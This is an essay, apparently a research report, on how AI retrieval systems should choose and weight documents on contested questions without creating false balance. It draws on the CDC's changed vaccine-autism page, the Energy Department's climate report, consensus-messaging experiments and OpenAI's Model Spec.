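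The agency also judges the evidence on each side by different standards. It acknowledges that reviews found strong evidence of no association between autism and the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, then discounts the underlying studies because they are observational and can't prove causation. Yet it treats a correlation between autism rates and the number of childhood vaccines as a reason for further research. It also picks out a higher rate of Asperger's syndrome in one group of children from a large Danish study that found no increased risk from aluminium in vaccines. A study that makes 100 comparisons will produce about five statistically significant results by chance even if there are no real effects.

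Scientists objected at once. CIDRAP's *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy* cites 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering 5.6 million people. It also quotes the president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, who called the conclusion that there is no link between vaccines and autism "clear and unambiguous". Helen Tager-Flusberg, who leads a coalition of more than 300 autism researchers, said the CDC had misrepresented the evidence and that the known causes of autism are mainly genetic.

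The CDC has kept most of the new text. It had left the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", with an asterisk and a footnote explaining that the heading remained only because of an agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate's health committee. An edit in July 2026 changed only this footnote, which now states that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism, according to Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026). NOTUS's *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism* found that the page still cited a 2010 study of the hepatitis B vaccine that its publisher retracted in May.

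By August, President Trump had ordered changes to the childhood vaccine schedule and publicly blamed vaccines for the rise in autism. The health secretary's own research had still produced no evidence of a link (Seitz and Armour, 2026, *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls*).

### The Energy Department's climate report

In July 2025 the US Department of Energy released *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, a report by five researchers whom the energy secretary had chosen. Christy, Curry and colleagues concluded that warming from carbon dioxide appears to do less economic damage than people commonly believe, and that aggressive cuts in emissions could do more harm than good. They did not deny that carbon dioxide warms the planet. The 97% figure does not settle the dispute because the disagreement is mostly about how severe the effects are, which surveys have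 covered far less often.

More than 85 climate experts responded to the DOE report within the 30-day comment period with a review of over 400 pages. In the summary of *Climate Experts’ Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report*, Dessler and Kopp (2025) accuse the report of selective citation and give examples. The DOE report emphasises that the number of hurricanes reaching the United States shows no trend, but leaves out evidence that hurricanes are becoming more intense. It tests climate models against the Corn Belt, which covers less than 1% of the planet and where changes in land use have helped offset warming. It finds "no obvious acceleration" in sea-level rise, although the global rate rose from about 0.08 inches a year in 1992 to 0.18 in 2024.

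The reviewers also found that nearly 11% of the report's citations were to its own authors' work, and in two chapters the share was above a quarter. In the IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science, the average was 2.4% and the highest for any chapter was 5.1%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because a team of five will cite itself more often than a team of hundreds, but it still shows how little independent support some chapters had.

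The 85 reviewers organised themselves and were not a random sample of climate scientists, so 85 against 5 does not measure consensus. They also acknowledged that, in the time available, they had probably made errors of their own. A department spokesperson defended the process, telling Inside Climate News for *Dozens of Scientists Call DOE Climate Report ‘Fundamentally Incorrect’* that government scientists had reviewed the report internally and that the comment period opened it to wider review. Steven Koonin, one of the five, told The Japan Times (2025) that the critics' response looked like exactly the kind of discussion the group had hoped for. Another, Ross McKitrick, calls the report a draft in *Clearing up some misconceptions about the DoE report* (2026) and explains that a lawsuit led to the suspension of the group's work.

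The plaintiffs won that lawsuit on 30 January 2026, when a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law on advisory committees (Bloomberg Government, *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares*, 2026). The law requires such committees to work openly and to have a fairly balanced membership. The ruling concerned how the department formed and ran the group, not whether the report's science is right.

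The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cited the report 22 times when it proposed to repeal its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. According to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback*, the EPA repealed the finding on legal grounds and stated in the final rule that it did not rely on the report. By then, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, had concluded in a peer-reviewed assessment, *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare*, that the evidence of harm had grown stronger since 2009. In May 2026, the Department of Energy's *Climate* page still presented the five authors' findings and did not mention that the EPA had declined to rely on them.

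### What would a rule that trusts official sites retrieve?

Suppose a system gives priority to US government websites, and someone asks whether vaccines cause autism. The CDC's page would probably rank near the top, because its title matches the question and the CDC is the most obvious agency to consult. The system would then treat that page as expert opinion even though it departs from the research. The language model might make this worse, since most of the models that Schuster and colleagues tested favored government sources over newspapers when the two conflicted.

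The result would also depend on which passage of the page the system picked. A passage containing the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" could easily omit the footnote that qualifies it. Another contains the statement that this claim is not evidence-based. A third reports strong evidence that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is not associated with autism. A program that labels stance could label these three passages differently, and they could then fill slots on both sides of a stance quota, even though they come from one page.

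An old search index might still hold the CDC's main page on vaccines and autism as it read before November 2025. Patient Care Online (2025) reported that after that page changed, other CDC pages still stated that vaccines are not associated with autism. A system could therefore find official documents on both sides and present them as a disagreement among experts, when one agency had rewritten one page and not others.

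On climate change, a system following the rule would find the Energy Department's report but might miss better assessments. The IPCC and the National Academies do not publish on US government domains. Dessler and Kopp note that the National Climate Assessments, which the government produced with several rounds of expert review, were on a government website that went offline on 30 June 2025. If a system retrieved the Energy Department's report and the experts' response to it, each would fill one slot, and the report's five authors would appear to have as much support as the rest of the field.

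Agencies still publish a great deal of reliable data and guidance, so dropping official sites altogether would be an overreaction. It would be more careful to treat each agency as one source and check it against sources outside that government's control, such as systematic reviews, professional societies and health agencies abroad. One minister cannot rewrite all of these sources, although they are not fully independent because they rely on the same studies.

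A system could also check whether an agency had new evidence when it changed its position. The four reviews that the CDC quotes on infant vaccines were between four and 34 years old when it rewrote the page, and the recent Danish study it discusses had found no increased risk. By contrast, the panel that endorsed antibiotics for ulcers in 1994 had a decade of new research. The system could compare the date of a revision with the dates of the studies behind it and flag a mismatch for a person to examine. It would sometimes flag an honest correction, since an agency may realise that it misread old studies.

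## Can a minority view be shown without overstating it?

A set of ten documents must either leave out a view that 3% of experts hold or give it more than its share. Reporters have the same problem in a short article, and one solution is to include the minority view and tell readers separately how much support it has.

### Weight-of-evidence reporting

Sharon Dunwoody, one of the two researchers who had called balance a surrogate for validity checks, proposed a solution in *Weight-of-Evidence Reporting* (Nieman Reports, 2005). She still wanted reporters to quote people accurately and include more than one point of view, but she also asked them to say where most of the evidence and expert opinion lay at the time. Reporters can find out what most specialists think without deciding who is right.

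Dunwoody's reason was that reporters and readers understand balance differently. A reporter who quotes several views means that the truth is somewhere among them, but readers in experiments took such stories to mean that nobody knows the truth.

Her example was a 2005 news story in *Science* by Richard Kerr about whether melting polar ice could shut down the exchange of warm and cold water in the Atlantic. Kerr quoted scientists who still considered a shutdown a major concern and others who thought it less likely than other disasters. He also made clear that most specialists held the second view.

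*Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a 2026 review, criticises news coverage of a September 2025 announcement for presenting the US president's warnings about the painkiller and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid. It recommends following the example of a *Nature* article that prominently quoted several independent experts on the lack of causal evidence.

### Outnumbering, warnings and rebuttals

A broadcaster could also show the weight of evidence by inviting five scientists and one dissenter. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, tested this in three experiments with 887 people, mostly students at German universities. The experiments are a fairly close human test of proportional shares.

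Participants read about an invented disease, dysomeria, and a recommended vaccine against it. They then watched a mock television discussion in which vaccine deniers questioned whether the vaccine was safe and whether health authorities could be trusted. Before and after the discussion, they rated their attitude to the vaccine and their intention to get it. In the second and third experiments, they also rated their confidence in its safety, its effectiveness and the authorities. All these ratings fell after the discussion.

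The panel had either three advocates and three deniers or five advocates and one denier. In some versions the advocates answered the denier's claims, and in others they stayed silent. In the last two experiments, some participants first read a short explanation of false balance. The table shows how much of the variation in participants' rating changes each strategy accounted for, after allowing for the other factors. Each range covers the three ratings.

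| Strategy | Experiment 2 (390 people) | Experiment 3 (396 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Advocates rebut the denier | 5.9–10.8% | 11.6–15.4% |
| Warning about false balance | 1.9–3.7% | 0.3–2.2% |
| Five advocates and one denier | 0.4% or less | 0.2–0.6% |

Outnumbering the deniers had no significant overall effect on any rating in any experiment. In the first experiment, with 101 students, it seemed to improve attitudes slightly when an advocate also gave a rebuttal, but this pattern did not reappear in the two larger experiments. About 80% of participants remembered exactly how many advocates had taken part, and the results were similar among those who remembered correctly, so inattention doesn't explain the lack of effect.

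A 9–1 set of documents might still work better than a 5–1 panel. Only one person per side spoke in the first two experiments. Everyone spoke in the third, but the researchers divided the same arguments among them, so a larger group made no more arguments. All the advocates also worked for the same agency, and viewers may have treated them as one source. Nine independent documents would usually contain more arguments than one. But the experiments are evidence against assuming that people will infer the weight of evidence from the number of voices on each side.

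The warning reduced the damage to intentions and confidence in both experiments, and to attitudes in the first. It explained false balance in general terms, without saying whether the coming discussion was an example. In the urn experiment by López-Pérez and colleagues, a general notice that some draws were hidden made little difference. Perhaps the warning about false balance did better because it explained how the distortion works.

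Rebuttals had the largest effect. A system that includes a document arguing for a minority view should therefore also look for one that rebuts the same argument. Neither a stance quota nor a proportional split guarantees a rebuttal, because nine documents can support the majority view without mentioning the minority's best argument.

### Telling readers where experts stand

In other experiments, researchers told people directly how expert opinion was divided. Kohl, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *The influence of weight-of-evidence strategies on audience perceptions of (un)certainty*, found that this information could reduce the uncertainty people feel after reading conflicting claims with very unequal support.

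In *When Fairness is Flawed* (2021), Imundo and Rapp ran three experiments on climate change. Contrarian claims lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when paired with a mainstream view and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. The estimates did not drop among people who then read a statement about the broader consensus, and some of their estimates and beliefs rose. In Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021), the researchers suggest that reporters could use such statements to include fringe voices, "if that's considered an important goal".

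Cook and colleagues found much the same in the experiment in which a balanced article lowered estimates of scientific agreement by about five points. A message about the consensus, presented with the article, neutralised that effect.

These results are compatible with Koehler's finding that opposing comments made participants see less agreement even when they had the exact figures. Suppose people who have read nothing believe that 70% of scientists agree. A weight statement alone raises their estimate to 90%, and two opposing quotes then lower it to 85%. These readers are still better informed than when they started, so the statement has more than made up for the quotes. But their estimate is five points lower than that of people who read only the statement, which is the comparison Koehler made.

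The questions also differed. Koehler's clearest result was about people's general impressions of expert agreement, while climate researchers usually ask what percentage of experts agree. People may be able to repeat that percentage correctly even if they feel that experts disagree.

The wording and presentation of a weight statement may also matter. Koehler's participants had to interpret a table, while a sentence can state plainly that nearly all experts agree. But a vague sentence may not be enough. In a 2015 experiment by Kortenkamp and Basten, which Koehler cites, describing an expert as one of the few who disagree did not entirely remove the effect of false balance. In another 2015 experiment, by Dixon and colleagues, figures did more to protect people's own beliefs when they appeared with a photograph of scientists. Timing is less likely to explain the different results, because showing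 Koehler's table before or after the comments made no difference to perceived agreement.

Koehler suggests several reasons why exact figures might not fully protect readers, each with different implications for what would help. People may fail to discount a comment that somebody chose because it disagrees, in which case a reminder of how it was chosen might help. Two opposing comments may also lead people to think in terms of two sides and drift towards the middle. If so, showing more comments in proportion should help. Or seeing disagreement may itself make people less certain, in which case including any dissent will have some of that effect, however clearly the system states its weight.

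### Does knowing the consensus change minds?

In 2015 van der Linden, Leiserowitz, Feinberg and Maibach described perceived scientific agreement as a "gateway belief". They argued that telling people about the 97% consensus on climate change raises their estimate of expert agreement, which strengthens their own beliefs about climate change and, in turn, their support for action.

Dan Kahan disputed this in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017), a reanalysis of their data. The team had randomly assigned 1,104 people to eleven groups, ten of which saw some version of the 97% message while the eleventh read unrelated news. The message raised estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 percentage points. On 100-point scales, it raised belief in climate change by only 1.3 points and support for action by 2.5, and neither difference was statistically significant.

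Kahan also objected to the original statistical model, which estimated the message's effect only on perceived agreement. Its later links, from perceived agreement to belief and from belief to support, were correlations. People who perceived more agreement tended to believe more strongly, but this did not show that the message had caused the stronger belief.

The reanalysis does not prove that the message had no effect on support. If the groups were of similar size, the control group had only about 100 people. Kahan's figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 7. Many participants also started near the top of the scale.

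Rode, Iqbal and colleagues (2021), in *Using a News Article to Convey Climate Science Consensus Information*, tested a less obvious message. They took a real news story about how climate change could raise the price of beer and added two sentences about the scientific consensus near the end. Their 1,048 participants read the story with or without these sentences, read a one-line consensus statement, or answered the questions before reading anything:

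| What people read first | Average estimate of scientific agreement |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.9% |
| Beer story | 80.9% |
| Beer story with two sentences on the consensus | 84.6% |
| One-line consensus statement | 86.1% |

The difference between the last two rows was not significant, so a weight statement may still work inside a longer text about something else. But participants had to stay on the story for at least a minute, and ordinary readers might never reach the end. The consensus information did not significantly change belief in climate change, its perceived impact or support for action. It also did not produce the backlash among conservatives that some earlier experiments had found. Rode and colleagues note that the effects on these other attitudes may have been too small to detect.

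That seems the best explanation. Across 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination, a single consensus message raised perceived consensus by an average of 0.55 standard deviations and belief in the facts by 0.12. An experiment needs about 52 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.55, and about 1,090 to have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.12. Rode and colleagues had about 260 people in each group, and the control group that Kahan reanalysed was smaller still, so both experiments could easily have missed an average-sized effect on belief.

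The change in belief may not last, either. Kahan cites an experiment by Deryugina and Shurchkov in which reading a consensus message immediately made people more convinced that humans cause climate change. Six months later, their answers no longer differed significantly from those they gave before reading it.

This dispute matters more to climate campaigners, who want people to support a policy, than to designers of retrieval systems, who only need a weight statement in an answer to inform readers of how experts are divided. Both sides accept that consensus messages improve this knowledge.

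### Explaining the evidence behind the consensus

Readers who see a figure such as 97% learn that experts agree, but not why. In *How to balance Balanced Reporting and Reliable Reporting*, the philosopher Gerken (2019) proposes that reporters describe the evidence itself. Gerken starts from two principles that many journalists accept. One is to report opposing hypotheses without favouring any, and the other is to report the most reliably supported hypotheses and leave out the rest.

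The first principle misleads people when the views have unequal support. Gerken considers the second too strict because it would exclude new, untested hypotheses, as well as a possible side effect that doctors think unlikely but worth checking. Scientists take such possibilities seriously, so reporters should be free to mention them.

Under Gerken's revised principle, a report of opposing hypotheses should reflect "the nature and strength of their respective scientific justifications". The principle doesn't require reporters to include every view. A story about the movement of tectonic plates can leave out the flat-Earth theory, but a reporter who mentions it must make clear that it has no scientific support.

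One of Gerken's examples is a 2019 CNN story about a study that found no link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. The story quoted an expert who described 17 earlier studies from seven countries, involving hundreds of thousands of children. It also reported that Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper, which had started the scare, rested on 12 children whose details he had altered or misrepresented. Readers can judge the difference in evidence from these details, without a survey of scientists.

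In 2017, Dunwoody and Kohl proposed renaming their own approach "weight of experts" because it mostly reports how expert opinion divides. Gerken thinks information about expert opinion and information about the evidence can work together, since the evidence explains why experts agree, but worries that some readers take a consensus figure as a sign of partisan values.

Support for Gerken's principle is mostly indirect. In one experiment that Gerken cites, people were more likely to accept human-caused warming after reading how the greenhouse effect works. Describing evidence is also harder than quoting a percentage, and Gerken accepts that reporters often lack the space or expertise to do it. For retrieval, the great advantage of this approach is that it works on questions where nobody has polled the experts. In the drug example, a system could state that ten trials of 40 patients each found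 a benefit and one trial of 10,000 found none.

### Ten slots with weights

The designer of a retrieval system can choose documents that explain each view worth describing and provide information about each view's weight separately. This is close to Neyman's approach to surveys, which uses weights to correct a disproportionate sample.

In the ten-slot example, experts divide 97 to 3 between A and B. To correct for an uneven choice of documents, the designer can give each document a weight:

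weight = share of experts who hold the position ÷ number of documents for it

| Set (A–B) | Weight of each A document | Weight of each B document | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 0.194 | 0.006 | 32 to 1 |
| 8–2 | 0.121 | 0.015 | 8 to 1 |
| 9–1 | 0.108 | 0.030 | 3.6 to 1 |

In every row, the weights add up to 0.97 for A and 0.03 for B, so in principle all three sets can convey the right split. The 10–0 set can't, because it has no document for B that could be given the 3% weight.

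However, people and models use weights imperfectly, and the last column shows how much each set depends on them. A reader who ignored the weights would think B had half the support in the 5–5 set, a fifth in the 8–2 set and a tenth in the 9–1 set. So when one position has far more support than the other, starting with a lopsided set is safer than correcting an even one with weights.

A ten-document set split 8–2 between majority view A and minority view B could contain the two best documents for B, two that answer B's arguments, a systematic review that supports A, and five documents that support A using different methods. If B's supporters have only one argument, a second document for B would add little, and a 9–1 split would be better.

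The designer can pass the weight to the model in several ways, such as labelling each document with the type and size of the study and whether the document repeats another source. Labels suit Gerken's approach, but they describe one document at a time and do not show how opinion divides across a whole field.

A separate summary can show how specialists are divided. For the 8–2 set, it could read: "In a survey of specialists, about 97% held A and 3% held B. This set of ten documents includes two that support B so that the answer can explain that view. The number of documents on each side does not measure support." The summary would also need to give the survey's date and its definition of a specialist. When no survey exists, the summary should describe the main evidence instead of inferring a split from the documents.

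The systematic review needs no special software because the model can cite it like any other document. However, a model that counts passages may give a review of 40 trials the same weight as each of the other nine passages in a set of ten. A designer could reduce this risk by labelling the review as well.

The user also needs the weight statement, but a model asked for a short answer may leave it out. A program could print the statement beside the answer. The statement should be at least as well sourced as the answer, because a mistake in it could mislead everyone who asks the question. For example, a system that took its statement on vaccines and autism from the CDC's current page would make a settled question look open.

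### What have researchers tested on models?

Researchers have tested parts of this approach on language models. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, reminders about each source's track record, which were similar to labels on documents, helped some models.

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) tried a related approach in *ConflictScore*, having a model judge how trustworthy each retrieved document was before it revised its answers on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness. Accuracy rose from 85.03% to 85.19%, about one more correct answer in 600. Neither team combined a set chosen for coverage with a statement of how experts are divided, so the main part of the proposal remains untested on models.

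Liu, Halfaker and colleagues' main contribution is a way to measure how answers handle conflicting documents. A program breaks an answer into small claims and compares each claim with each document, which can support it, contradict it or be irrelevant. A document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it. The program then calculates two scores, and lower is better for both:

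- ConflictScore-Count is the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts.
- ConflictScore-Ratio is the number of contradicting documents divided by the number that support or contradict the claim, averaged over all claims.

The program detected conflicts with 93% accuracy on 2,293 test cases, and many of the errors the researchers checked came from faulty labels in the test data.

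Would the scores reward false balance? Suppose a set contains nine documents for A and one for B, none of which mentions how experts divide. If an answer consists of one claim and the program follows its rules exactly, the scores would be:

| Answer | Count | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| "A is true." | 1 | 0.1 |
| "B is true." | 1 | 0.9 |
| "There is evidence for A and evidence for B." | 0 | 0 |
| "Most evidence supports A, though a little supports B." | 0 | 0 |

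The third answer gets a perfect score because every document supports part of it, but it is also the kind of statement that made Dixon and Clarke's readers think experts were divided. The first answer is close to what 97% of experts would say, yet it gets the worst possible count. The scores therefore rank false balance above a plain statement of the majority view. The fourth answer, which conveys the weight of evidence, scores the same as the third.

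This is less of a problem when the disagreement is substantive. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a chatbot recommended vaccination for everyone, although some of its sources listed medical exceptions. Mentioning the exceptions would have made the answer more accurate and also improved its score.

The researchers acknowledge that the scores give equal weight to a conspiracy website and an authoritative reference, and suggest weighting documents by reliability. That would solve only part of the problem. With the 9–1 weights from the previous table, the ratio for "A is true" would fall from 0.1 to 0.03, but the vague answer would still score zero because no document contradicts it.

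Adding a document that gives the expert split would help a little. An answer that experts are evenly divided would then contradict at least that document and score worse. "There is evidence for A and evidence for B" would still not contradict it, since it gives no proportions.

Asking models to be balanced hardly changed their scores. Liu and colleagues had three models write three-paragraph reports from conflicting documents on 100 topics. Without special instructions, 51% to 54% of the claims in the reports had support from one document but conflicted with at least one other. A brief instruction to hedge and consider all perspectives lowered these figures by one or two percentage points. More detailed instructions made little further difference for two of the models and gave the third a worse score than no instructions did.

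Liu and colleagues suspect that detailed instructions led models to attribute each view to its source. If the program splits "one study found a benefit and another found none" into two claims, each claim can conflict with the other study, so the program counts one careful sentence as two one-sided claims. Dunwoody's kind of reporting, which attributes opposing views and then states how much weight each carries, could lose points in the same way.

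Information about conflicts can still help a model find the right answer. On the truthfulness test, Liu and colleagues told four models where their first answers conflicted with the documents and asked them to answer again. Among the questions with conflicts, the models corrected between 37% and 74% of their wrong answers and changed fewer than 4% of their right answers to wrong ones. Asked whether it is illegal to chew gum in Singapore, for example, one model first answered correctly that the law bans only importing and selling it, then switched to the wrong answer because several authoritative-looking documents were wrong. The test required the models to choose one of two answers, so it could not measure whether they would have given a vague "both sides" answer in free text.

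A better test for false balance would use the method that Cook and colleagues used for news articles. Researchers could give people only the system's answer, ask them what percentage of experts hold A, and compare their estimates with the real figure. They could also ask people to explain B's main argument, to check that the answer covered the minority view at all.

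## Which standard suits which question, and who decides?

Expert consensus is a sensible standard for whether vaccines cause autism, but not for whether euthanasia should be legal, because a doctor's opinion on that counts for no more than anyone else's. A designer therefore has to work out what kind of question a user has asked before selecting evidence, and people can disagree about the kind of question as fiercely as about the answer.

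### Four kinds of question

Most contested questions concern settled facts, open questions of fact, values, or a mixture of these. One test is whether everyone in the dispute would agree if they accepted the same facts. If they would still disagree, the question is at least partly about values; otherwise it is factual. A factual question is settled when specialists no longer expect new evidence to change the answer, and open when the existing evidence still fits more than one answer.

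The consensus-share standard has the strongest case for questions about settled facts, since agreement among people who know the research is a good guide to what it shows. The strongest practical objection is that it can leave users without a reply to an argument they have already heard. A parent who asks whether vaccines cause autism has probably heard an argument that they do, and all ten retrieved documents might ignore it. The designer can meet this objection without including an advocate for the link if one of the ten documents explains the argument and why it fails. If the user asks what supporters of the link believe, the set also needs something in their own words.

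On open questions of fact, the set should describe the positions still under debate and the best evidence for each. Koehler's economists, for example, were split almost evenly over whether a higher minimum wage costs jobs. Filling the slots in proportion to their votes would show that they disagree, but not why. They may rely on studies of different cities or of larger and smaller increases, so a document that explains the conflicting results could be more useful than another one supporting either side.

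However, somebody has to decide which positions are still in serious contention, and a designer with no numbers to follow may include a weak hypothesis because it is interesting. The share of experts who support each position can help with that decision. Suppose 60%, 30% and 10% of specialists support three different explanations for a disease. Strict proportions would give the explanations six, three and one of ten slots. The designer could instead use the shares only to establish that all three belong, give each two documents, and use the other four slots for studies that test the explanations against one another. The designer would then report the 60–30–10 split in a weight statement.

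The case for equal time is strongest on questions of value, because nobody is an expert on how much liberty is worth the way a virologist is an expert on measles. Moral philosophers know the arguments better than most people, so their work is worth consulting when choosing a document for each position, but their knowledge is a poor reason to weight positions by how many philosophers hold them. Matching the set to current public opinion would give people less chance to change their minds. That matters even though democracies decide such questions by voting, because people hear the arguments before they vote.

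Deciding what should get equal room is the harder problem. Few people would want a set on slavery to give its defenders half the slots. The result also depends on how the designer counts positions. Suppose a proposal has one group of supporters and three groups of opponents, who object on grounds of liberty, religion and cost. The opponents get 75% of the set if each group has equal slots, but 50% if each side does. Counting positions by what they recommend, regardless of the reasons, at least stops a side from gaining slots by splitting into more groups.

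Many political questions mix facts and values, and the factual part is easy to overlook. Triedman and Shmatikov define every issue in their benchmark as a matter of opinion, but one issue is whether employers should require vaccination, which depends partly on how well vaccines work.

Jagannathan and Morse (2026), in *News Journalism and the Principles of Objectivity*, show how to separate facts from values in such a question. Their example is the American debate over single-payer health care, a system in which the government would insure everyone. Supporters promise that people can keep their doctors, and critics warn of a government takeover. These slogans rest on factual claims, such as the prediction that a system like Canada's would cut costs without lowering quality. Jagannathan and Morse want reporters to examine those claims and then connect them to the values that each side seldom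 states. The separation is never complete because, as they point out, words such as "murder" and "lie" state a fact and express a judgement at once.

A retrieval system splits a question by running a separate search for each part. The main objection is that the user asked one question and needs one answer. The parts can also depend on each other. For example, how much compulsion people will accept often depends on how well it works. The model therefore has to combine the results into one answer.

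### Should a school require measles vaccination?

This question has a part of every kind. The safety and effectiveness of the vaccine are settled. Cochrane, which pools the results of medical studies, estimated in a 2021 review that one dose prevents about 95% of measles cases and two doses about 96%, and found no evidence of a link with autism. The vaccine's side effects include occasional seizures brought on by fever, and children with severely weakened immune systems should not have it.

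The effect of a requirement is less settled. After California stopped accepting exemptions for personal or religious belief in 2016, the vaccination rate among children starting school rose by roughly three percentage points, while medical exemptions became slightly more common. Other measures, such as reminders and free clinics at schools, might have achieved some of the same increase.

In a school of 400 pupils where 90% have had the vaccine, a three-point rise would mean 12 more vaccinated children and leave 28 without it. People who agree on every number can disagree about whether that gain justifies turning away children whose parents still refuse, because that is a question of value.

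With ten slots, a designer might divide the set like this:

| Part | Slots | Documents | Weight statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the vaccine safe and effective? | 3 | A systematic review; a guide to side effects and medical exceptions; an explanation of why researchers reject the autism link | "Very strong evidence shows that the vaccine prevents measles and does not cause autism. Serious side effects are rare." |
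| What do school requirements achieve? | 4 | Two studies of new requirements with different results; one of reminders or free clinics; one of families who avoid the rule | "Requirements have usually raised vaccination rates. How much they add to other measures is less certain." |
| How should a school weigh liberty against protection? | 3 | One case for medical exemptions only; one for exemptions on grounds of conscience as well; one for no requirement | "Research cannot settle this part. Each position has one document, however many people hold it." |

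Someone who wants only medical exemptions could correctly complain that two of the three documents on values argue for something more lenient, and someone who opposes any requirement could correctly complain that two of the three accept one. With only three documents, the selection probably can't be any fairer.

A more serious complaint is that seven of the ten documents are about facts. A parent who believes that no school may override a family's medical decisions would consider most of them irrelevant, and could fairly say that the allocation makes the question look more factual than it is. The designer could replace one or two of them with documents about values, but there is no formula for how many.

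A single stance quota for the whole question would probably do worse. An article claiming that the vaccine causes autism could fill one of the slots against the requirement, so a false factual claim would take a place meant for a moral view. An essay on parental rights that repeats the autism claim in passing creates the same problem on a smaller scale. The designer should look for an essay that makes the moral case without that claim. If there is none, the document that rebuts the claim becomes essential.

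The model may also start with a strong leaning. When given no arguments, each of the five models that Triedman and Shmatikov tested on their full benchmark took one side on employers' vaccine mandates in at least 95% of its answers. The test required the models to choose a side, so their answers might have been more balanced in free text. Still, a designer shouldn't assume that three evenly chosen documents will produce an even-handed paragraph.

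### Two ways to get the classification wrong

A system can treat a settled question as open, or an open question as settled. Different people suffer in each case:

| Error | Who is harmed |
|---|---|
| Treating a settled question as open | Patients who turn down an effective treatment; babies too young for a vaccine, who depend on others having it; customers who pay for remedies that don't work |
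| Treating an open question as settled | Patients who accept a treatment with unknown risks; researchers with a reasonable alternative that nobody reads; anyone who relied on the answer, if it later changes |

Jagannathan and Morse describe cases that fit both errors, and blame them on the same ideal of objectivity. They say American journalism schools and newsrooms teach reporters to give the facts without interpretation, favour no side in a political debate, and avoid emotive language. In the 1950s, such principles stopped reporters from assessing Senator Joseph McCarthy's accusations of communism, so they passed on some they knew were false. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, reporters regularly repeated official statements, including advice against wearing masks, without enough scrutiny. Jagannathan and Morse argue that avoiding interpretation pushes reporters towards official sources, because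 a press release looks like plain fact.

Jagannathan and Morse conclude that the principles are reasonable rules of thumb, but that journalists should set them aside when they get in the way of informing citizens or holding powerful people to account. Journalists who treat neutrality as a requirement end up with what they call "a faulty balance". Their example is a *New York Times* story on Donald Trump's first impeachment that used the phrase "both sides" four times and mostly avoided the facts behind the impeachment. A stance quota is the strictest form of this requirement, because it stays the same whatever the facts about the question are.

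The philosopher Carrie Figdor accepts that editors have to select, but argues that their choices can be objective if they rest on reasons that anyone should accept. Jagannathan and Morse reply that an editor who puts a foreign war above a feel-good story relies on a view of what citizens need to know, and that some citizens will reject that view. A designer who decides which positions on school vaccination deserve a slot also relies on a view that some people will reject.

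Their own proposal is harder to apply to AI. They want journalists to stay out of party politics while using political judgement to protect democratic debate, somewhat like civil servants whose first duty is to the public. But partisans will suspect bias in any judgement about which politicians argue in bad faith. People who dislike one newspaper's judgement can read another, whereas a single AI product may serve supporters of every party in dozens of countries, not all of them democracies. A written rule that outsiders can check is more valuable for such a product, even if a good editor would sometimes do better.

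It is tempting to choose between the two errors by comparing their costs. Let p be the probability that a question really is settled, S the harm from treating a settled question as open, and O the harm from treating an open question as settled. Treating the question as settled does less expected harm when:

p × S > (1 − p) × O, which is the same as p > O ÷ (S + O)

If the harms are equal, the threshold for presenting a question as settled is 50%. If needless doubt about a vaccine would do nine times as much harm as false certainty, the threshold falls to 10% (1 ÷ 10). The designer would then present a question as settled while believing it 85% likely to be open. That would be dishonest, and people would trust the system less when they found out. Unequal harms are a good reason to check some classifications more carefully than others, but the answer should still describe the evidence as it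 is.

### What AI companies and the US government ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told models to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support on factual questions. On moral questions such as euthanasia, models were to explain the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. OpenAI made an exception for violations of fundamental human rights, so a model should plainly call slavery and genocide wrong. OpenAI also listed selective emphasis and omitting viewpoints as ways a model could improperly steer a user.

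When a topic has several significant views, the same version's instruction to models was to "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidence can conflict, and the phrase does not specify whose acceptance counts. On a pure question of value there is little evidence to measure, so a literal reading would give popular views more room. But OpenAI's own sample answers on taxing the wealthy and on affirmative action give each side about the same space.

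OpenAI announced on 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that it had reorganised the Spec around five values: staying faithful to what people intend, minimising harm, being honest and open, supporting people's agency and acting with care. Honesty and support for agency bear directly on contested questions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about, which matters most when facts are disputed. Supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which is a reason to show the alternatives when values are disputed.

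In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the old and new texts similar in philosophy and in practice, so the older passages are probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's approach. He mainly criticizes the new examples, many of which have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. The 2025 examples for contested questions had the same weakness. "Is the Earth flat?" and "Should euthanasia be legal?" are easy to classify, but a question about school vaccination is harder because it is both factual and moral.

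The new Spec also has several pages on using context, such as earlier conversations and stored memories, to work out what a user wants, which could affect retrieval. If a stored memory shows that a user distrusts vaccines, the system might reasonably add a document that addresses their worry, but it should not treat vaccine safety as an open question to suit them.

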